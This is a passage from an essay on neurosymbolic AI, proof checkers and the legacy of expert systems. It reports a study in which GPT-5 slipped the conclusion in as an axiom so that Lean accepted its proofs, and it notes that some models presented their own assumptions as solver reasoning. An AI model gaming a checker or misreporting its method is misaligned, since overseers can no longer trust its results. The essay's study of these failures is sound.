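| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the solver than alone. With the solver, two of the other models scored below the 48% that a program would have scored by always choosing the most common answer. The usual mistake was that the translation left out a linking assumption, so the solver found no connection where one held.

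The middle column is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues told the models to reach their verdicts by running the solver's logic, but the models often reported verdicts the solver did not produce. The models apparently filled the gaps with their own assumptions and presented the result as formal reasoning.

Lawyers make such assumptions too. One clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Most readers would take this to include information shared in speech, but strict logic needs the further premise that speech is a form of disclosure. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples from an existing dataset by the strict standard, and 89 that lawyers would have called settled became undecided. The two labellers still disagreed on 19% of the cases. A solver that applies the strict standard is useful for finding the assumptions a contract depends on,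 but many of its answers would not help a client who asked what the contract meant.

### Measuring translation errors

A solver needs a correct translation of every relevant sentence. If a model translates each sentence correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will translate every sentence correctly in only about 60% of ten-sentence problems (0.95¹⁰).

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, tested three small open models. The models' translations matched the reference answer for 66% to 74% of sentences in the standard artificial sets, but for only 23% in a new set of longer sentences. Larger commercial models would do better, but Clark and Katz chose small ones because they were interested in catching errors.

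Their program, also called FOL-Proof, checks translations against a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand. It uses the grammar to find every meaning a sentence can have. "Every student read a book", for instance, could mean that they all read the same book or that each read a book, possibly a different one. The program accepts a translation if a solver can prove it equivalent to one of these meanings. If the grammar can't handle the sentence, the program gives no verdict, much as MYCIN answered "unrecognized response".

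When Clark and Katz let a solver answer only the questions whose every sentence had passed this check, it made no mistakes but answered only 25.5% of the ProofWriter questions and 56.7% of the PrOntoQA questions. Without the check, the best of the three models gave a solver usable input for more of the ProofWriter questions, and 87% of the resulting answers were right. Which approach is better depends on whether a person is available to handle the unanswered questions. FOL-Proof also needed separate settings for each set of problems, so using it on real contracts would take further work.

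Translating mathematics is harder in some ways, but the best models have become good at it. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, asked models to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs. An agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and read its error messages produced a version that Lean accepted as well formed for 87.2% of the statements. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the translation kept the original meaning for only 57.7% of the 227 statements. Human reviewers overruled 13 of the models' rejections, which would raise the figure to about 63%.

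Zhang and colleagues also found that the error messages accounted for most of the agent's gain in well-formed output, but nearly half of the extra translations had the wrong meaning. Logic-LM's correction step had the same weakness three years earlier.

GPT-5.2 graded translations from two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and accepted 83% from each, compared with 21% of its own when it had one attempt and no tools. A closer review by two models, one of them Opus 5.5, found that only 4 of the 54 well-formed translations GPT-5.2 rejected were wrong. That is 4 errors in 454 attempts, though GPT-5.2 may also have accepted some wrong translations. Translating textbook mathematics is no longer much of an obstacle for the strongest models. Contracts and everyday language leave more unstated, and nobody appears to have run the contract test on models this strong.

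### Olympiad geometry

Another kind of hybrid uses a language model to look for a solution and a symbolic system to carry out or check the steps. Its best-known early success was AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024. It solved geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top secondary-school students.

AlphaGeometry uses a symbolic engine that applies rules of geometry to deduce everything it can from the given facts. Often the proof also needs a point or line that is not in the diagram. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, it helps to draw a line from the midpoint of the third side to the opposite corner, splitting the triangle into two matching halves. When the engine gets stuck, a language model suggests such an addition and the engine runs again. These steps repeat until the engine reaches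 the goal or time runs out. The language model learned from 100 million computer-generated examples, not from human proofs.

The developers compared several provers on 30 olympiad problems translated by hand into the program's language. HAGeo, a purely symbolic program from late 2025, was tested on the same problems. It uses hand-designed rules of thumb to choose additions to the diagram and runs on ordinary processors.

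| Prover | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Wu's method, the best earlier program | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| The same engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average human gold medallist | 25.9 |
| HAGeo | 28 |

The language model let the system solve 11 more problems than the engine could alone, which was strong evidence for the hybrid in 2024. HAGeo's result weakens the claim that a neural network was necessary, because even adding points to the diagram at random reached the level of an average silver medallist. School geometry has a small set of exact rules and a limited number of sensible points to add, so a fast search can try many of them. Symbolic programs had also kept their lead on this kind of problem before 2012.

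In July 2024, Google DeepMind combined an improved AlphaGeometry with AlphaProof, a program for algebra and number theory. AlphaProof proposes proof steps in Lean, Lean rejects any that are invalid, and the model learns from the proofs that succeed. Its developers trained it on tens of millions of formal statements that another model had translated from problems written in ordinary language. Bad translations did little harm in training, since proving a slightly different statement is still good practice. The two programs scored 28 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, equal to a silver medal. People first had to translate the olympiad problems into formal language, and the programs took up to three days to solve some of them.

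At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. They worked in ordinary language and within the students' time limit of two sessions of four and a half hours. Both solved the contest's only geometry problem, but one problem is too few to show whether they were better at geometry than AlphaGeometry. Their clear advantage was breadth, because they needed no translator into formal language and no separate program for each subject. However, experts had to read their proofs to check them.

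### Fermat's Last Theorem

By 2026 models could write computer-checked proofs far longer than any olympiad solution. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, in 129 pages that drew on a large body of earlier work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days, largely on its own. The Lean proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

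The work ran on Prove2Me, a platform partly from Columbia University. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group involved, the platform stores a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs, so many agents can work on different branches at once. Lean checks every piece, so one agent's failure cannot damage the rest of the proof, and errors do not accumulate as they do when a model writes one long chain of reasoning.

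Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a separate project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, compiled the code and ran a checking tool on it. He reported in *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, that the code passed, although it took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Lean's entire mathematics library. He thought the work told mathematicians essentially nothing new about the theorem, since he was already 99.9% sure that the proof was right. He considered it important as a sign that machines will soon be able to check new research as it appears, including work that relies on results "known to the experts" but never properly written down.

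### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms and from what it has already checked. Readers of Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* therefore don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof or read all 13 million lines. According to the paper, the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no unproved placeholders.

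Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement takes a few lines and involves only whole numbers, powers and addition. It is harder for theorems about more elaborate objects. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Anyone reading a formal version would have to confirm the definitions of 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. A translation error in a solver problem can be anywhere in the premises, but in a finished proof it can only be in the final statement or the definitions it uses.

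In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (2026), Asher used AI agents to compare parts of the Lean proof with the papers it follows. Some intermediate theorems covered only the special cases that the proof needed, and others used different definitions. None of the differences he investigated was a mathematical error, and none affects the final theorem. But anyone reusing one of the 29,500 intermediate results would have to check what it actually states.

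The checker can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw that made Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem, short enough to fit in a screenshot. The flaw affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. It gives little reason to doubt Claude's proof, which follows the published argument at great length, but it is a good reason to check important proofs with a corrected version of Lean, and preferably with a second checker.

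Invented axioms are a greater risk outside mathematics. Lean's library supplies tested definitions of numbers and groups, but for a problem about Netflix shows or lease terms, the model has to write the premises itself. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested models that first wrote the premises and then, in a separate step, had to prove the conclusion without changing them. GPT-5 added new axioms in the second step in 107 of 909 attempts. Most often it added the conclusion itself as an axiom, so Lean accepted the proof.

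Comparing the two steps exposes such additions. DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed the premises between steps, but it sometimes mistranslated them at the start, and the comparison can't detect those errors. In one problem it turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and its written reasoning acknowledged the change. These faults were rare when the models wrote the premises and the proof together. But a proof checker would still accept the grocer's false rule about cheese, because it doesn't check whether premises are true.

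### Letting the model write the rules

Language models can also write a rule base once for an ordinary inference engine to run. This could reduce the work of collecting specialists' knowledge, which was the main expense for expert-system vendors in the 1980s. In an early attempt, Douglas Lenat and Gary Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence about touching a blue object in Paris into the logical language of Cyc, Lenat's common-sense project. According to Scientific American, the result amazed the Cyc team at first, but the team then noticed that GPT-3 had mistakenly written that the date was touching the object.

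Newer models are much more accurate. In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026) used a program to prompt a model for the concepts related to a topic, then for the concepts related to those, and store the answers as Prolog facts. They checked ten random lines on each of 25 topics against reference works. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 248 of the 250 lines right and GPT-4.1 got 249. They estimated that GPT-4.1 could produce about 25,000 facts in an hour for $10.50, whereas INTERNIST-1's disease profiles had taken 15 person-years.

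The comparison favors the models because its topics, such as Kafka, Plato and the Cold War, produced mostly encyclopedia facts. A diagnostic program needs to know how strongly a finding points to a disease, which is much harder to look up. Language models repeat specialists' mistakes about such numbers, as o1-preview did with urinary infections. The study also measured only whether the facts were true, not whether important ones were missing.

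Checking also becomes most of the work. At an error rate of 0.8%, about 200 of 25,000 facts would be false, and a specialist who spent a minute on each fact would need more than 400 hours to find them all. That is still far less work than interviewing specialists and writing the rules by hand, but it requires the same scarce people.

Law is a more promising field because legislators have already written the rules down. GPT-6 did far better on the complete tax returns that Han and colleagues used when it wrote a program to calculate them than when it worked through each return itself. The accountants' returns provided an answer key, so a developer could test the program against them and correct each mistake for every future taxpayer. A model that calculates each return afresh can make a new mistake every time. Claude Opus 5.5 made mistakes in a similar program, so model-written code still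 needs this testing.

Public agencies may want more human control over such systems. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype chatbot built from an 11-page Danish guideline for people who had been in contact with someone infected with Covid-19. A legal expert highlights passages, and software helps turn them into a diagram of steps, conditions and deadlines. A rule engine runs the diagram and determines what applies, while the language model is used only for the conversation with the citizen. Chalkidis and colleagues argue that a caseworker can't reasonably be accountable for a chatbot's answer without seeing valid legal reasoning for it.

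This keeps the model from inventing law, but it can still misunderstand the citizen. If it records that someone lives with the infected person when they only met outdoors, the engine will apply the rules correctly to the wrong facts. Chalkidis and colleagues also say that purely symbolic legal systems failed to spread because of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Their highlighting tool reduces the work of acquiring knowledge but still needs an expert.

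Language models have therefore removed much of the bottleneck where the knowledge is already in print. They should also make upkeep cheaper, since a model can redraft the affected rules when a law or a product catalogue changes, though someone must still test the new version. But models cannot learn from text what nobody has written down, such as how the two specialists at General Motors' finance arm recognised a dealer heading for bankruptcy. A model could perhaps interview such people and test its draft rules on old cases, as Stanford's knowledge engineers did. To find out whether this works, researchers would have to compare the resulting program with the specialists on cases that neither had seen.

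## What the failures of expert systems imply for claims about logic and AI today

Hybrid systems have revived the debate over how much explicit logic AI needs, and all sides cite expert systems. Some people admire the way those programs reasoned and want language models to gain the same ability. Others treat the collapse of the 1980s market for expert systems as proof that the approach was wrong from the start. Both groups rely on premises that the record contradicts or leaves open.

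### Sound inference and better reasoning

Walid Saba of Northeastern University wrote the Communications of the ACM essay *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation* when OpenAI's o1 was new. In it, he imagines two robots that have to work out 3 × (5 + 2). One has general procedures for addition and multiplication. The other has learned from many worked examples and answers by finding the most similar one. Both may answer 21, but only the robot with the procedures can evaluate any expression it receives.

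Saba argues that reliable reasoning needs rules with variables, such as a procedure for adding *m* and *n* that works for any numbers, and that neural networks cannot hold such rules because they only compare things for similarity. Saba concludes that language models will "never" manage high-level reasoning or planning, however large they become.

The premise about rules holds for arithmetic, where a few procedures cover every case. In most fields, a rule with variables generalises only over the things its author included. The grocer's Rule 2 applies to every food on the dairy list, but it is wrong about Parmesan and does not cover salmon. Expert systems had many rules with variables and were still brittle.

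The premise about neural networks has held up less well. Saba's evidence was that o1 could not solve a sliding-tile puzzle and that random moves would probably have been better than its intermediate steps. But Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many of Corrêa and colleagues' planning problems as the best planner did, even when random strings replaced every name. A program that only looked up similar text should have failed nearly all of them.

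Language models have also solved problems with no existing solution to look up. Willison (2026) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who learned early in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to Aaronson (2026).

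Saba's argument about explanation is stronger, since nobody can read a language model's method from its weights. But Saba also holds that whoever can explain a process understands it, and that whoever understands it can explain it. Two cases fit that view poorly. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly by one method and then clearly explained a different one. MYCIN could display every rule it had used, but it contained none of the medical theory behind them.

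In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue more carefully that a trustworthy AI should combine a language model with an inference engine. Training teaches a language model to produce plausible text, not correct text. In one of their examples, ChatGPT told them that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during it. An inference engine derives only what follows from its premises, and it can record the source of each one. People need that kind of account before they can trust a system with important decisions.

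In one example of Cyc's method, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and the program has to work out whether the person is smiling. Its six rules of thumb include that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, and that people smile when something makes them happy. The program assumes that the person is not smiling, combines the rules one pair at a time, and reaches a contradiction, so it concludes that the person is smiling.

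Lenat and Marcus call this reasoning "100% logically sound". But its rules are true only most of the time, so the two describe the result as a strong argument, not a proof. This concession gives up much of the advantage. Cyc often produced arguments a hundred steps long. If each step relied on a separate rule that held 99% of the time, the chance that all of them held would be 37%, the same figure that sceptics use against language models. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of usually-true steps can go wrong. In a *Nature* article, Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, called turning common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea", because commonsense rules have so many exceptions.

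Cyc dealt with exceptions by collecting arguments for and against each answer and preferring the more specific ones. Given the rules that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of the city of Vitoria speak Basque, Cyc concludes that Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, speaks Basque at home. The preference is sensible, but the answer then depends entirely on whether the statement about Vitoria is true.

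Sound inference in its general form was also too slow to use. Cyc's logic was expressive enough to state nearly anything people say in English, and no fast general method for reasoning in such a logic is known. Cyc had a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat noticed that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row and switched it off, with no effect except that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

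Cyc's reasoning relied on more than 1,100 specialised modules, up from 20 in 1989. One module stored chains of locations in advance, so Cyc could look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way instead of deducing it link by link. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, its developers showed its reasoning to human experts, asked those experts how they avoided the slow steps, and often wrote another module from the answer. So the knowledge acquisition bottleneck affected Cyc's reasoning as well as its facts.

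Lenat and Marcus can fairly reply that a person can find and correct a false premise, which nobody can do with a language model's weights. They also suggest using logic to check statistics, as a project with the Cleveland Clinic did. Statistical analysis had linked many genetic mutations to diseases, but the links were very unreliable. Cyc searched for a causal chain to explain each link, such as a mutation that affected a protein and, ten steps later, weakened the patient's bones. The chain often implied something else that researchers could check in the patients' records, such as a slightly raised level of vitamin D. The premises need not be certain when logic is used this way, because researchers keep only the chains that the records support. Lenat and Marcus give no success rate for this method.

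Outsiders have had little chance to find out how well Cyc reasons. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which continues Lenat and Marcus's case with a different logic system, suggests that Cyc's lukewarm reception may be because it is closed and proprietary.

### The claim that symbolic AI is a dead end

The opposite argument is that expert systems were the most serious attempt to build AI from explicit rules, they failed, and nobody should try again. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has been a blunt critic of symbolic AI. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025) reports that he told an audience in 2018 that combining neural networks with symbolic systems was like adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. Hinton said all recent progress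 had come from data, "not from people putting programs inside".

People who hold this view often cite Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, but the essay never mentions expert systems. It is about knowledge that researchers build in by hand, and it recommends search as well as learning. A search through the legal moves in chess is as symbolic as anything in MYCIN. Some summaries leave out search. Scientific American illustrates the essay with chess programs that were "simply fed lots of game data", but the program in Sutton's example won by search and learned very little.

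The dead-end argument treats two separate questions as one: whether a program's knowledge is explicit, and whether people entered it by hand.

| | People supplied the knowledge | A program learned or found it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules or statements | MYCIN, XCON, Cyc | Michalski's learned soybean rules, AlexNot's grid programs, Claude's Lean proofs |
| Numerical features or weights | Visual features that researchers designed before 2012 | Language models |

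Expert systems and language models differ both in how they represent knowledge and in where they get it, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. The soybean study avoids this problem because it compared two sets of explicit rules. The rules a program learned put the right disease first far more often than the rules drawn from pathologists' descriptions. In that study, the weakness was how people had supplied the knowledge, not the use of rules.

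The two questions have again had different answers in chess, where learning replaced hand-made judgement but symbolic search remained. TechTalks' *The real "Bitter Lesson" of artificial intelligence* (2022) objects to Sutton's account because chess search programs relied on features that people had designed. That was true of Deep Blue and still largely true of the best programs in 2012. Today's strongest program, Stockfish, judges positions with a neural network but still searches a tree of legal moves.

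Sutton has moved closer to the dead-end reading, telling a journalist in 2025 that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". His remark combines two properties, being symbolic and being manually crafted. The record, from XCON's upkeep to Cyc's decades of data entry, strongly supports it as a warning about manual crafting, but it is a weak objection to a tool such as Lean. People also wrote Lean's logic by hand, but they wrote it once for all of mathematics and don't need to add a rule for every new theorem.

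DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods plus computing power keep winning, and asks for which kinds of problem this holds. It may not hold for rare genetic diseases, where Exomiser, which uses curated profiles, beat all seven language models. Sutton's supporters could answer that DeepRare narrowed the gap by giving a language model tools, but several of those tools contain knowledge that specialists curated, so the system still relies on hand-made knowledge, now in its tools.

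### A proof that rules cannot match language models

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further and uses the history of expert systems in a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that people could fully explain a language model.
2. They would then have a set of human-readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
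4. History and practice have demonstrated that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore cannot cover everything the model can do, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly those that nobody can capture in rules.

The proof fails because "expert system" changes its meaning between steps 3 and 4. In step 3 it covers every possible set of readable rules, but in step 4 it has to mean the programs people built, since only those have a history. The weaknesses of MYCIN and XCON are little evidence about rule sets that nobody has written. To fix this, Cheng would have to show that no possible set of rules can match a language model, which is what the proof is meant to establish.

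Whether a matching set of rules exists depends on what "human-readable" means. A language model is a program that multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order, so somebody could print every operation as a separate rule, including the random draw that picks each word. A person could read any one of these rules but not all of them. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and reading one per second without sleeping would take about 5,500 years. If "human-readable" means that a person can read each rule, then a matching set exists and step 4 is false. If it means that a person can grasp the whole set, the proof shows at most that language models are too complicated for that, which few people doubt.

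"Strictly weaker" is also historically inaccurate, because it implies that language models can do everything expert systems could. The hand-written Prolog program for the SARA tax test calculates tax more reliably than any language model in the 2026 comparison, though people had to translate the cases for it.

Cheng has a better argument, based on tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up as "we know more than we can tell". An old Chinese parable describes a cook named Ding who carves an ox perfectly. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last cut. Cheng argues that if-then rules cannot capture this skill even in principle, however many are written, because the rules are discrete and each quantity depends continuously on the others. Hubert Dreyfus made a similar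 objection to expert systems.

But equations often describe continuous dependence, and a rule can contain an equation. The pull on each planet depends on the positions of all the others, and Newton's laws, which fit in a few lines, are enough to predict those positions many years ahead. Cheng also points out that no geometric term exactly describes the shape of a watermelon. A list of measured points could describe it to the nearest millimetre, which would be accurate enough to design a crate.

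Specialists know more than they can tell. In the soybean study, the pathologists could not say how much weight each sign should have, but the learning program then produced if-then rules that captured that knowledge. So the knowledge could be written down even though the specialists could not put it into words.

Cheng could reply that diagnosing soybean diseases is a tiny problem compared with human language, and that nobody has produced a readable set of rules that converses or translates as well as a language model. Both points are true, and they make Cheng's thesis a reasonable but unproven prediction. Researchers would refute it if they extracted a compact, readable program from a large neural network and the program gave the same answers as the network on new inputs.

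Cheng also argues that language models could not supply the explanation themselves, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that a complex formal system cannot fully describe itself. The theorem is actually that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, has some statements it can neither prove nor disprove. This is a limit on proof, not description, and programmers have long written programs that print their own complete code.

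### Whether hybrids have already won

Gary Marcus has argued for about thirty years that AI needs both neural networks and symbols, and he now says he has been proved right. He argues that neural networks learn well but generalise poorly, while symbolic systems do the reverse. In his view, the best recent systems are good because they combine the two, so future progress will come more from better combinations than from larger models.

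After the source code of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code leaked, Marcus pointed in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* to a 3,167-line file at the centre of the code. Much of the file is one large if-then statement with 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels deep. Marcus concluded that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling. He put it in the same class as AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and Code Interpreter, which lets OpenAI's models write and run Python programs.

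Whether an AI system combines neural networks with symbolic methods depends on what counts as a combination. Nearly all software contains if-then statements, and even a plain language model needs an ordinary program to pick each token, add it to the text and run the network again. If that were enough, GPT-2 would be a hybrid, yet Marcus calls it a pure language model. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, considers it obvious that a language model with a code interpreter is neurosymbolic. But in a footnote to *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) say it is debated whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver, and they leave the question open.

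A more useful question than the label is what the symbolic part contributes.

| System | Work of the symbolic part | Source of its rules |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Deduces facts about the diagram | Developers, from textbook geometry |
| Language model with Lean | Rejects invalid steps | Lean's general logic |
| Language model with Python | Runs a program | The model, which writes the program |
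| Claude Code's control program | Matches patterns in a fixed loop | Anthropic's programmers |
| Language model alone | Picks each token and adds it to the text | Ordinary software |

A calculator, a solver or a proof checker does part of the reasoning, so a system that relies on one can fairly be called a hybrid. The case for calling Claude Code a hybrid because of its control program is much weaker. None of these systems gets its rules by interviewing specialists about their judgement, which was the laborious part of building an expert system. Their success is therefore evidence for using exact tools, not for returning to knowledge engineering.

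There is good evidence that exact tools help. GPT-6 completed far more of Han and colleagues' tax returns without error when it wrote a program to calculate them. In the article that Scientific American reprinted, Jiayuan Mao, a researcher who trained at MIT, said that a pure neural network needed 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on questions about the positions of coloured objects, while a hybrid needed a tenth as many and reached 92% with a hundredth as many.

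In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus cites a Tufts University study of robots playing the Tower of Hanoi. With three blocks, a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, and the best neural model 34%. With four blocks, which were not in the training of either kind of system, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models failed completely. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. Marcus acknowledges that the hybrid was built for this purpose, which limits the result. As XCON's history would suggest, a system designed around a puzzle should beat a general one at that puzzle. It is harder to build a hybrid that works on tasks its designers did not foresee.

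Other results count against the claim that the symbolic part explains the success. At the mathematical olympiad, language models that worked in ordinary language did better in 2025 than Google DeepMind's hybrids did the year before. Adding a solver to GPT-4 lowered its score on PrOntoQA. A leaked file can show that Claude Code's control program is complicated, but not how much the program contributes. Measuring that would require running an older model with the same control program, and the newer model with a very simple one.

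In the Riemann proof, by contrast, symbolic software made the result trustworthy but did not produce the argument. Alpöge's written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), too many for a human referee to check in a reasonable time. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on the Lean code and announced the next day that every step was valid (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

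In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) gives much of the credit for the proof to Alpöge, who guided the model for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. That may be right about this proof, but it would be wrong as a general rule, because OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, and Torres notes that most came from a single prompt.

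Critics who follow Sutton can accept the successes of exact tools and still deny that they vindicate Marcus. Python and Lean are general tools, and language models learn to use them by training, so the systems rely on learning and computation, as the bitter lesson recommends. Marcus can answer that Hinton rejected such combinations outright, and that he himself never proposed abandoning neural networks. In a 2018 article, he called deep learning "one tool among many". Belle and Marcus also say only that hybrids are "likely necessary" for progress, not that they are sufficient. This position is defensible, but it is much weaker than the claim that hybrids have won.

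One testable version of the claim is that a language model with a solver or checker will keep outperforming the same model without one on long, exact problems, at equal cost, however good the models become. This would be false if the gap closed and stayed closed over several generations of models. Corrêa and colleagues' planning results do not settle the question, because they compared language models with planners and did not test the two together. The results do suggest that a combination would have done better, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and the planners were each far ahead on different subjects, and a system that chose well between them would have solved more problems than either did alone.

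### Arguing from a single boom

All four arguments generalise from a short period of history. *Likewise! AI Presumption*, by Robin Hill in Communications of the ACM, compares that period with the present. The builders of expert systems assumed that intelligence consisted of facts and reasoning, turned these into databases and logic, and expected to need only to scale them up. They then had to add probabilities, common sense and other patches. The developers of language models assume that intelligence is in language, which they take to mean written text. They too have had to make additions, such as training on human feedback.

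The parallel with expert systems is useful because it identifies a testable assumption, that text contains most of what a program needs to know. Hill cautions that past hubris "is not proof that current efforts will fail". An analogy like this can suggest where to look for problems, but only tests can show whether they exist.

The cases are also few and not randomly chosen. Published studies compared only a handful of expert systems with specialists or rival methods, and builders chose tasks that suited their systems. XCON might have failed if its developers had started with DEC's PDP-11 computers, and MYCIN's narrow field hid its weaknesses. Critics of language models look for tasks that the models fail, such as Saba's tile puzzle and Apple's Tower of Hanoi. The record therefore gives a poor idea of how either kind of system does on an average task.

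Changes in hardware and data make the old failures harder to interpret. Marcus pointed out in 2018 that people developed symbolic systems with vastly less data and computing power than they have now. This is a strong point about programs that search, as the later progress of logic solvers and the geometry program HAGeo suggests. For programs that depend on hand-entered knowledge, Cyc is a fairly direct test of whether more time would have helped. By 2023 the project had used 2,000 person-years, the amount Lenat had once thought would let it learn the rest by reading. Yet Lenat and Marcus still wrote that its grasp of English was often not good enough. More money might not have helped much either, since they report that larger teams generally got less done in total.

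Another reason the end of the boom is poor evidence about the method is that it was largely a business failure. Many of the systems Gill traced had met their technical goals before their owners stopped using them. Likewise, the commercial success of language models is no evidence that they reason well.
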